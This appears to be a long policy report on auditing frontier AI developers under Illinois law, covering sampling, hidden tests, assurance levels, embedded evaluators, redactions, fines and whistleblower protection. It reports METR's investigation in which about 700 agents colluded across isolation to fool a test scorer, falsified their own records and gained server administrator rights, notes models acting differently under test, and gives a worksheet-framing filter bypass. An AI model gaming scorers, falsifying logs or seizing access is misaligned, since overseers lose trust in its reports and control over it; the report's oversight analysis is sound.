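If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For example, if the company won't hand over the release log, the auditor should report that it could not establish whether there were any unauthorised releases and that the company withheld the evidence, rather than report that it found none.

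### Checking the design, then the operation

The auditor first checks the control's design, because hundreds of genuine signatures prove little if the control is faulty. A good method is to trace one release from the first biological test to the launch with the people who did the work, asking at each step how an untested model could still get through. The auditor can then ask an engineer to submit a harmless dummy file without a signature. If the release system accepts it, the design has failed.

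To check whether a control worked in practice, the auditor needs records from the whole period. Suppose staff at the imaginary company approved 1,000 requests to use unreleased models during the year. The auditor picks 59 approvals at random, compares each with the access logs and finds nothing wrong. If 5% of all approvals were faulty, each pick would have a 95% chance of being sound, and the chance that all 59 were sound would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A higher fault rate would make that chance even lower, so the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the approvals are faulty.

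For a limit of 1%, the auditor needs a sample of 299 records, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 5%. Both this figure and the 59 records needed for a 5% limit assume that the sample contains no faults. To allow for one fault under the 5% limit, the auditor must plan for 93 records.

These results provide limited assurance, because "fewer than 5%" of 1,000 approvals could still mean 49 faulty ones. If 20 were faulty, a sample of 59 would miss all of them about 29% of the time. If only one was faulty, the sample would have a 5.9% chance of including it, and the auditor would need to check 950 records for a 95% chance of finding it. One faulty approval may be trivial in a company's expense claims, but at an AI developer it could let a dangerous model onto the open internet.

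The auditor should therefore supplement the random sample with records that look risky, such as approvals granted just before a launch or edited later. These extra records are more likely to expose a fault. The percentages above apply only to the random sample, and only if the auditor, not the developer, selects it.

### Finding what the list leaves out

Suppose the test team ran 1,040 tests but gave the auditor a list of 1,000, leaving out 40 biological tests with alarming results. The auditor could check every record on the list and find them all accurate without discovering the omission, so taking a larger sample from the list wouldn't help.

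To find a test missing from the list, the auditor has to start with other traces the test would have left and check them against the list. Every test uses computing power, and the system that schedules work on the company's chips keeps its own log. Suppose the 1,000 listed tests account for 50,000 chip-hours, but the log shows 58,000 for the test team. The team explains that 5,000 hours went to runs that crashed and 1,000 to fixing software. The remaining 2,000 hours belong to 40 completed runs that nobody listed.

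The auditor has to make the comparison job by job. A company with 100,000 chips has about 876 million chip-hours a year, and 2,000 would be too few to notice in that total. Totals are more useful for finding a hidden training run, which takes far more computing than a test. The auditor should also check payments to cloud providers, in case the company ran something on rented chips that its own log doesn't cover. Brundage and colleagues warn that this kind of accounting is technically hard and that auditors at lower assurance levels will probably have to take claims about computing on trust.

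Other traces are easier to check:

- If the company numbers its tests in order, a gap in the numbers needs an explanation.
- Outside testing firms can tell the auditor directly how many rounds of tests they ran, as a bank confirms a cash balance to a financial auditor.
- Internal drafts of a release report may mention results that are missing from the published version.

Staff may also know about things that left no record. The auditor can ask each tester separately which tests they ran and whether any result later disappeared. If five people in a team of 50 know about the missing tests, an auditor who interviews ten at random has about a 69% chance of meeting at least one of them. If the company picks the ten, the chance may be close to zero. Those who know must also be willing to talk, so the interviews should take place without managers, and staff should have a protected way to contact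 the auditor later.

### Testing the models

Many audit questions don't require the auditor to run a model. For example, the auditor can check the release log to see whether a reviewer signed off on time. But if the developer claims that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, the auditor should repeat some of the tests on the stored version and see whether the results match. It should also confirm that customers are using that version. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical patterns in the answers from the stored version and the one customers use.

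Repeating the developer's own tests won't reveal whether they were too easy. For that, the auditor needs questions the developer hasn't seen, and the ability to switch off the model's filters to find out what it could do if the filters failed. The developer should agree not to keep the questions or train on them. The auditor can also plant distinctive text among the questions to help show later whether the developer broke that agreement. Models may behave differently during tests, so a good result does not guarantee good behaviour in ordinary use.

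### Forming a conclusion at one of four levels

Finally, the auditor decides how serious the faults are and how strong a conclusion its evidence can support. Illinois requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied", but does not specify how confident the auditor must be. One auditor could reach that conclusion after three weeks of reading documents and another after six months of testing controls, and the public might not notice the difference.

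In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels to make such differences visible. Their estimates of cost and readiness are very uncertain.

| Level | Access | What the auditor can conclude | What it can miss | Readiness and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model; selected documents and statements from staff | It found no glaring problem in one system | Differences between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | Feasible now; $300,000–$600,000 |
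| 2: moderate | Several months; some access to model internals, sampled logs, decision records, past incidents and interviews | The company did what it claimed in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Forecast for early to mid-2026; $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to all models and the power to examine any decision, with continuous monitoring | Its conclusions about the whole company are very likely true | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Early 2027 at best; several million dollars a year |
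| 4: very high | Continuous; also tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | Its conclusions hold even if the company tries hard to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Late 2027 at best; several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes for granted. At level 1, the auditor largely accepts what the developer tells it. At level 2, it gathers its own evidence but assumes that the areas it samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it. A developer that keeps a second, secret test log could therefore pass even a careful level 2 audit.

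A level 3 auditor should catch most concealment, since it can look anywhere and can compare computing use with reported training runs. But the auditor still assumes that the monitoring works, and a developer that controls the computers producing the logs could in principle supply convincing false ones. Only a level 4 audit allows for the possibility that the company might have corrupted the monitoring, so it includes physical checks on the chips and uses teams that don't rely on one another. Level 4 is designed to rule out serious deception, but nobody has yet shown that this is achievable.

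Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. A drafter could reasonably require level 2 for audits that start in 2028. At that level, an auditor could confirm that the company followed its release rule for the launches the auditor examined. The auditor should state in its report that it could not rule out the company running another model in secret.

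### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The best-documented outside examination of a frontier developer so far followed the Hugging Face break-in. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. They sought to answer seven questions about what the agents did and why, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine.

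OpenAI did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, a benefit worth about $400,000. METR could describe the terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

The investigation shows how an outsider can deal with an incomplete list. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted that the set might be incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 records from a broader search, including some from the first set. METR then took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the record of the agent that wrote each one. From this it concluded that the agents in its data wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because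 parts of many records were missing, it estimated that its data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some also learned to falsify parts of their own records, which METR found in roughly 7% of the records, always on a small scale.

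The report is candid about its limits:

- The team could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.
- The records were far too long for people to read, so METR relied on AI agents to analyse them. These agents made mistakes, some of which the team did not notice for some time.
- The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that they were lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.
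- OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were all out of scope.

METR therefore produced strong evidence about what the agents did but almost none about whether OpenAI's controls were adequate, which is the question the Illinois audit has to answer. In late July, before its team went to OpenAI, METR set out what a fuller investigation would need. The Decoder reports that the list includes the ability to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

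METR also admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator that takes no fee but depends on future invitations has some of the same reasons for caution as an auditor that wants its contract renewed. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure, because the developer could no longer decide whether to let anyone in.

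### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own assessments of its models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might undermine the people or systems it works for. Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and other materials, and METR found that the evidence was "generally clearly represented" but that more analysis would help in some places. In May, METR (2026) published a review of another Anthropic report's section on the risk from models that automate research and development.

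Reviews like these help find gaps in a developer's argument and check what the developer removed from the public version. They provide less evidence about whether staff follow the rules. A reviewer can agree that a safeguard would make a model acceptably safe without confirming that the safeguard was switched on all year.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

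Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. These ties might make it hard for Accenture to qualify as Anthropic's auditor in Illinois, where an auditor and a developer may not have a financial interest in each other. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

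Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), goes further. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluator access, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in the lowest tier, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

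OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations. Their tasks are quite different:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its aim as finding out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans a separate assessment of the company's monitoring.
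- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

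The table compares the fullest arrangement at Anthropic with Apollo's arrangement at OpenAI. The Apollo column draws on the UA.News article *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims about specific models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others |
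| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Material that is infeasible to provide, a security risk or intellectual property |
| Publication | No veto; redactions in narrow, predefined categories | Own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence published |

The biggest difference is in contact with staff. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts one of Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a missing test would be unlikely to do so on those terms. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a condition quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can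 disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Slack is one of the few places where an auditor might find discussions that were never formally documented. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Mowshowitz praises the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He is right on the published terms, because an ordinary employee doesn't need permission to talk to a colleague.

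OpenAI's assessors have not yet reported, so only the terms of their work can be judged so far. OpenAI has linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls for an outside check on whether the company's internal controls operate in practice. Apollo's four claims and METR's single training run cover an important part of that check, but neither would show whether staff follow the release rule.

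Auditors who share an office with the developer's staff may lose their independence. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo worried about auditors making friends over staff drinks. Both concerns are reasonable, but keeping auditors away from staff would deprive them of their best source of information about omissions. A better safeguard is for a second team that never works in the building to review the evidence and the draft conclusions.

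### When a conclusion expires

Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Suppose the auditor concludes on 1 March that a model's filters block requests for help with biological weapons. On 20 March the company loosens the filters because customers complain that they block ordinary chemistry homework. The auditor's conclusion about the filters is now out of date, but its conclusion about who can sign a release still holds.

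They suggest that each conclusion should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and the changes that would invalidate it. The auditor would then re-examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, and review new models and serious incidents as they occur. METR similarly ties its reviews to dated versions. It reviewed the 11 February draft of Anthropic's sabotage report, then a revised version from 3 March, and committed to publishing another review if later changes affected its opinion (METR, 2026). The Illinois audit clause has no such mechanism, so a report on one model could remain on a developer's website long after customers had moved to the next.

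Continuous monitoring can shorten the gap. Software can alert the auditor within minutes when the released file changes, someone switches off a filter, or a large undeclared training run starts. It can also check every record, so the auditor does not have to rely on samples to find faults that a computer can recognise.

The software can't determine whether a change matters, and the field has not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review. If every small update sends an alert, people will start to ignore the alerts. The software also can't detect a group of chips that nobody has connected to it, so the auditor still needs invoices and interviews to find out whether one exists.

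The logs also need protection from both people and models. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator rights over the servers that held their message board, and a day later OpenAI made the copy of the board that METR analysed. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but cannot rule it out. An auditor that relies on monitoring should therefore have the logs copied, as they are written, to a system that neither the developer's staff nor its models can change.

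## Reporting findings, correcting faults and penalising concealment

Someone has to read the auditor's findings and act on them. The Illinois law is fairly detailed about what an audit report must contain, but has few rules about what happens after a report that identifies faults.

### What the report must contain

The text from the Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor's report to include:

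1. whether the developer has substantially complied
2. any material deviations, with an explanation of each, the reason for it and recommendations
3. a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real power
4. the names of the people who did the audit
5. any conflicts of interest, and how the auditor manages them
6. the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed
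7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The sixth item matters most to a careful reader because it shows whether the auditor tested controls or only read documents. For the third item, Latham & Watkins expects auditors to examine whether the people in charge have enough authority and resources. The law does not require the auditor to grade the faults or check whether the developer fixed last year's problems. An auditor can do both voluntarily, but a developer may prefer to hire one that does neither.

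US government auditing standards offer a good model for writing up a fault. Under them, a finding sets out the requirement, what happened, why it happened and its effect. For the imaginary company with the release rule, a finding might read: "The framework requires a reviewer to approve the tested version. On 14 March 2028 the company released a version that nobody had tested. The release system checked for a signature but not which version it covered. Customers used the untested model for nine days." An auditor who wanted to please the client could obscure the same facts with a vague statement that "certain release procedures would benefit from enhancement".

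### Who sees which version

The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The state therefore gets the same version as the public. Both offices can also access the report on request, but again with redactions.

The drafters seem to have expected the state to hold the full report in some cases. The law exempts "any unredacted version" held by either office, along with the auditor's working papers, from public records requests. But no clause requires the developer to hand these over. The attorney general could presumably demand the full report in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue, and the redactions might hide that reason. Illinois could fix this by removing the allowance for redactions from the access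 clause, since the exemption from public records requests already protects the secrets.

The law also doesn't require the board to see the report. Directors should get the full version straight from the auditor, as Commerce Department officials would under the FRONTIER Act, before executives can summarise it for them.

Illinois sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A developer must retain an auditor every year, but the 30 days start only when it receives the report. The developer could keep asking for changes to a draft, so a damaging report on 2028 might not appear until late 2029. A fixed deadline, such as four months after the end of the year under review, would prevent this.

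### Redactions that protect and redactions that conceal

An Illinois developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must keep the original text and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why. California and New York have the same rule for the documents that developers publish under those states' laws.

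Suppose an auditor writes this:

> In May 2028 the model answered 31 of 40 dangerous biology questions when users presented them as a school worksheet. The reviewer refused to approve the release. The head of product overrode the refusal, and the model went on sale the next day.

The company could reasonably black out "when users presented them as a school worksheet", because an attacker could learn from those words how to get past the filters. The public would still learn that the model failed and that an executive released it anyway. But if the company blacked out the last two sentences as a trade secret about its release process, readers would probably assume it had found the problem in time.

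The second redaction is probably unlawful. The law does not permit redactions to avoid embarrassment or to protect ordinary business confidentiality, which it mentions only as a reason to restrict what auditors may copy or remove. The attorney general could argue that an over-redacted report is not a "compliant document" and seek a fine, but only someone who has read the original can tell that the redaction hides an override.

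Some details are dangerous to publish but important to readers. The figure of 31 out of 40 might encourage an attacker to keep trying, but without it readers can't judge how serious the failure was. The auditor could write "most of the questions" in the public version instead.

| Who checks the redactions | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer, as in the three state laws | Fast, and few people see the secrets | The developer decides what to hide about itself |
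| The auditor, in a public statement | It has already read the full text | It may want the developer's business next year |
| A regulator with the full report | It can compare developers and challenge weak excuses | It needs secure storage and expert staff |
| A judge or arbitrator | Neutral | Slow, and somebody must suspect a problem first |

METR commented publicly on OpenAI's redactions in its Hugging Face report, and the Illinois law could require auditors to do the same with little added burden. If a regulator also had the right to read the full text, a misleading redaction would be much riskier for the developer. A law could also list facts that nobody may redact, such as the number of material deviations, whether an executive overrode a control, and whether the company has fixed the fault. These facts probably wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

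### What can follow a bad finding

In Illinois, a bad finding has no automatic consequence beyond publication. The auditor makes recommendations, but the developer does not have to adopt them. The next audit is the following year, and the developer can release more models in the meantime. The attorney general can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, and the audit report would be useful evidence.

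California and New York don't require an audit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), shows that an earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. Lawmakers removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services consider extra reporting requirements, including for information after an incident. The office could perhaps use this power to require progress reports on a fault, but probably not to stop a release.

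The EU has much stronger powers, but they depend on the European Commission's own investigation rather than a private audit. The European Commission's *Article 91* allows it to start by asking a developer for documents and information. Under its *Article 92*, it can then evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help and request access to the source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. Its *Article 93* also allows it to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that doesn't comply can be fined, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

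| Law or bill | Correction | Repeat check | Limit on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Recommendations only | Next yearly audit | None |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No audit findings to correct | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Commission can request measures | Commission can evaluate the model | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, very large developers | Developer must respond to recommendations | Commerce Department can order an extra assessment | Suspension if there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
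| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency recommends changes | Not central to the bill | Release generally depends on making those changes |

The consequence should match the seriousness of the fault. If a release system doesn't check which version the reviewer approved, the company could have 30 days to fix it and the auditor another 30 to test the repair. Until then, two people could check by hand before each launch that the release files match the approved version. A ban on new releases makes sense when a fault, such as the deletion of test records, means nobody can tell whether the next model is safe enough.

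Automatic bans also give a developer a strong reason to press the auditor to write "minor fault" instead of "serious fault" when a serious finding would stop a launch worth $50 million. A drafter who wants release limits should therefore first stop developers from choosing their own auditors, or let a regulator decide on the limit after reading the evidence.

### Fines and false statements

The three state laws have almost the same wording on false statements. They ban frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The laws exempt statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

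| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can seek or impose it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Misleading information | Banned, with a good-faith exception | Same | Same | Finable if incorrect, incomplete or misleading in reply to a request |
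| No audit | Lawful | Lawful | Finable from 2028 | No general duty to have one |

The state bans cover more developers than the fines do. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue must tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) provides fines only for large developers, and so do the other two laws. The young lab in the earlier example, which has very little revenue but a model as powerful as anyone's, could lie about its biological tests without facing a fine under any of the three laws.

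The bans aren't limited to public statements, so a lie to an auditor would probably violate them. Omissions are harder to classify. If a developer gives its auditor a list of 1,000 tests, leaves out 40 others and calls the list complete, that statement is false. If it hands over the same list without comment, its lawyers could argue that it made no statement about the other 40. The EU rule avoids this argument by covering incomplete information, though only in replies to the Commission. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* describes a separate EU fine for misleading notified bodies, the outside organisations that certify some high-risk AI systems. A similar clause on misleading auditors would be useful in Illinois.

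Both earlier states considered much higher fines. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million during the negotiations that also removed the audits. New York reduced its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois then adopted New York's figures.

### Whether the fines are large enough

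A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the chance of detection times the fine exceeds what the company gains by concealment:

*p* × *F* > *G*

If a violation has a 50% chance of being detected, Illinois's $3 million fine offsets a gain of up to $1.5 million. The fine for a first violation is capped at $1 million, which offsets a gain of only up to $500,000.

In May 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, or about $5.4 million an hour, so a gain of $1.5 million equals about 17 minutes of revenue. Hiding a fault would gain the company less than its full revenue, because customers would keep paying for existing models while it fixed the fault. Suppose disclosing the fault would delay a launch by two weeks and cost 1% of revenue during that time. At Anthropic's rate, the company would lose about $18 million, so a fine would have to exceed $36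 million to deter concealment at a 50% chance of detection. The Illinois maximum would be too small even if detection were certain.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. If that year's turnover were $47 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.41 billion.

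| Maximum fine | Gain it offsets at 50% detection | Gain it offsets at 10% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation: $1 million | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Illinois, later violation: $3 million | $1.5 million | $300,000 |
| EU, on $47 billion in turnover: $1.41 billion | $705 million | $141 million |

The full EU fine would deter concealment for the $18 million gain even if the chance of detection were only 1.3%. But the maximum fine is based on the preceding year's turnover, which helps fast-growing companies. If a company's revenue tripled in a year, 3% of the old figure would be 1% of the new one. The Commission may also impose far less than the maximum.

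### Costs that the formula leaves out

#### Several violations at once

One hidden fault can involve several violations. Suppose a large developer ignores its framework, publishes a non-compliant release report and then makes a false statement about its compliance. If courts treated these as three violations, the developer would pay at most $7 million in Illinois, $7 million in New York and $3 million in California. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected penalty would be half the $17 million total, or $8.5 million, which is about an hour and a half of Anthropic's revenue. The Illinois law doesn't define a "subsequent" violation, so a developer could argue that the higher limit for such violations applies only after a court has penalised it once.

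#### Lawsuits

The Illinois and New York laws don't give victims a new right to sue, and in California only the attorney general can seek the fines. People harmed by a model could still sue under ordinary negligence law, and a hidden audit finding would be powerful evidence. Investors in a listed company could sue over misleading statements. After a major accident, such claims could be far larger than any state fine, but they are a weak deterrent for faults that haven't yet hurt anyone.

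#### Lost customers

Large fines may still be necessary even if a scandal would cost a company far more in lost revenue. A company with $47 billion in yearly revenue that lost 1% of it after a scandal would lose $470 million, more than 150 times Illinois's highest fine for one violation. But customers may also leave when a company honestly discloses a serious fault, which gives it another reason to hide the fault.

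The extra loss from getting caught deters concealment. Suppose honest disclosure costs a company *D*, and a company that conceals is caught with probability *p*. If caught, it pays *D* anyway, plus a fine *F* and an extra loss of trust worth *L*. Disclosure has the lower expected cost if *p*(*D* + *F* + *L*) > *D*, which means that *F* + *L* must exceed *D*(1 − *p*)/*p*. If disclosure costs $100 million, the fine and the loss of trust must together exceed $100 million at a 50% chance of detection, and $400 million at 20%. A $3 million fine would be only 3% of the first amount and less than 1% of the second.

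#### Personal liability

When a company pays a fine for hiding a fault, the person who decided to hide it may lose nothing. An executive with a $5 million bonus tied to a launch date could gain from concealment even if it harmed the company. In financial reporting, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act addresses this by requiring chief executives and finance chiefs to certify the accounts. One who wilfully signs a false certification can face up to 20 years in prison.

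Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the audit report but doesn't require any executive to certify what the company told the auditor. A law could require the chief executive to confirm that the auditor received a complete list of models, tests and overrides. Prison for a wrong risk estimate would be unfair because honest experts disagree about such estimates, but a knowingly false list is much easier to judge. Even a modest personal penalty would probably matter more to the chief executive than a $3 million fine paid by shareholders.

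### Whistleblowers as another route to detection

An employee may know about a hidden test that an auditor might miss. If five people know, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 41%. If an audit independently has a 30% chance of finding the test, the combined chance of detection is about 59%. Colleagues often stay silent for the same reasons, though, so the real figure could be lower.

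California and Illinois protect "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a violation of their state's frontier AI law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but not proof. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or a covered colleague with power to investigate. In Illinois they can also report to the emergency management agency.

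Large developers in both states must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. They must share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, except that they don't share an accusation with the officer or director it concerns. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits California's law with recognising that employees need a secure channel and reminders of their rights.

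The protection still has several gaps:

- **Other staff:** a product engineer who notices a missing signature may not be a covered employee. California's lawmakers also removed contractors from an earlier version, although outside firms run many safety tests.
- **Auditors:** neither state lists the external auditor among the people an employee may tell. A tester who tells the auditor about 40 missing tests may therefore not have this protection.
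- **Reporters:** the special protections don't cover leaks to the press, which is how the public learned about Meta's break-in.
- **Smaller dangers:** a model that broke into one company's server might not pose a catastrophic risk, and the break-in might not violate the law either.

General whistleblower laws fill some of these gaps, and both states preserve other employees' rights under them. This matters particularly in Illinois, where the list of finable violations doesn't include retaliation and the frontier AI law creates no private right to sue. An employee fired there for a report would apparently have to rely on the older Whistleblower Act. In California, the employee can sue under the new law. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can order a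 temporary remedy before the case ends and award legal fees.

The Illinois law also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Other exemptions may protect such reports, but the legislature should correct the reference before employees have to depend on this exemption.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's final law has no whistleblower section. The state's general labour law still protects workers who report violations or serious dangers to public safety, but developers there don't have to set up the anonymous reporting channel that the other two states require.

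The simplest improvement would be to add external auditors to the list of protected recipients. This would cost developers almost nothing, and auditors would be more likely to hear about records that someone left out.

### When heavy penalties discourage companies from looking

A large fine for a known fault can discourage a developer from looking for faults. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer's logs contain evidence of a violation. A search would cost $1 million and would find any such evidence. If the developer doesn't search, outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering any violation. The fine is $100 million.

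If the company doesn't search for problems, its expected fine is 0.3 × 0.2 × $100 million, or $6 million. If it searches and reports what it finds, its expected cost is $1 million plus 0.3 × $100 million, or $31 million. A company that considers only these costs won't search. It may also tell staff to discuss problems by phone and write nothing down, which makes accidents worse and audits less effective.

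Leniency for prompt self-reporting can reverse this. If the fine falls by 90% for a company that reports itself, searching costs $1 million plus 0.3 × $10 million, or $4 million, which is cheaper than not looking. With these figures, the discount has to be at least about 83% for searching to cost no more than not looking.

Leniency achieves much less when the fine is small. With a $3 million fine, the expected fine for not looking is only $180,000. The search costs more than that, so a company would still save money by not looking, even if the state forgave the entire fine for companies that did. Low penalties make companies less afraid to look, but they also leave officials with little to offer those that do. High penalties with generous leniency for companies that look therefore work better than low penalties for all companies.

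The US Environmental Protection Agency generally waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through regular self-audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it within 60. The agency can still collect the money the company saved by breaking the rule. The waiver excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious actual harm. The incentives carry over well to AI, but a pollution limit is usually clearer than a duty to manage catastrophic risk. A developer might report many trivial lapses to look cooperative while keeping quiet about a serious one.

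An AI version could have a short deadline and require the developer to keep all related records. It should also end once an employee, auditor or reporter has raised the matter, so that a company can't wait to see whether anyone notices. Managers who know that a colleague could report first have a reason to hurry. OpenAI, for example, would have missed a 21-day deadline, because it took at least 29 days after finding the Medicare access to tell Australia about it.

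The state laws don't include a formal leniency scheme. They tie fines to the severity of the violation, and an attorney general could informally go easier on a company that came forward. A written policy would be more useful, because a company has to decide whether to search for violations before it knows how officials will react. The law should also penalise missing records separately. Otherwise a developer could destroy the evidence of a serious violation and risk only a small fine for poor record-keeping.

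Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit to find and fix problems before the first compulsory audits in 2028. Illinois wouldn't require developers to publish the report of a trial audit done in 2027. But executives who had read about a serious fault in that report could hardly claim good faith if they then told the public that their controls worked.

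## Judging whether legal duties work better than voluntary schemes

The first compulsory audits of frontier developers are more than a year away, so most of the evidence on whether legal duties reduce concealment comes from other industries. Some of those industries have relied on voluntary schemes and others on mandates, and researchers have measured a few of the results.

### What a fair comparison needs

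A fair test compares similar companies with and without the duty. This is difficult because laws usually cover the largest companies, which also have more lawyers, bigger safety teams and more reporters watching them. These companies might disclose more than others even without the law. Comparing the same companies before and after a law takes effect is also difficult, because other things change at the same time. For example, models became much better at hacking during 2026, so developers would probably have had more break-ins to report under any law.

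The test also needs a measure of concealment that doesn't rise merely because companies report more, such as the share of break-ins a developer doesn't disclose. Suppose an outside team searches a random sample of a developer's logs from the year before a reporting law and finds 20 break-ins, of which the developer had disclosed 5. A similar search a year after the law finds 30, of which the developer had disclosed 24. The undisclosed share has fallen from 75% to 20%, but the number of disclosures has almost quintupled, which on its own would make the company look far more dangerous.

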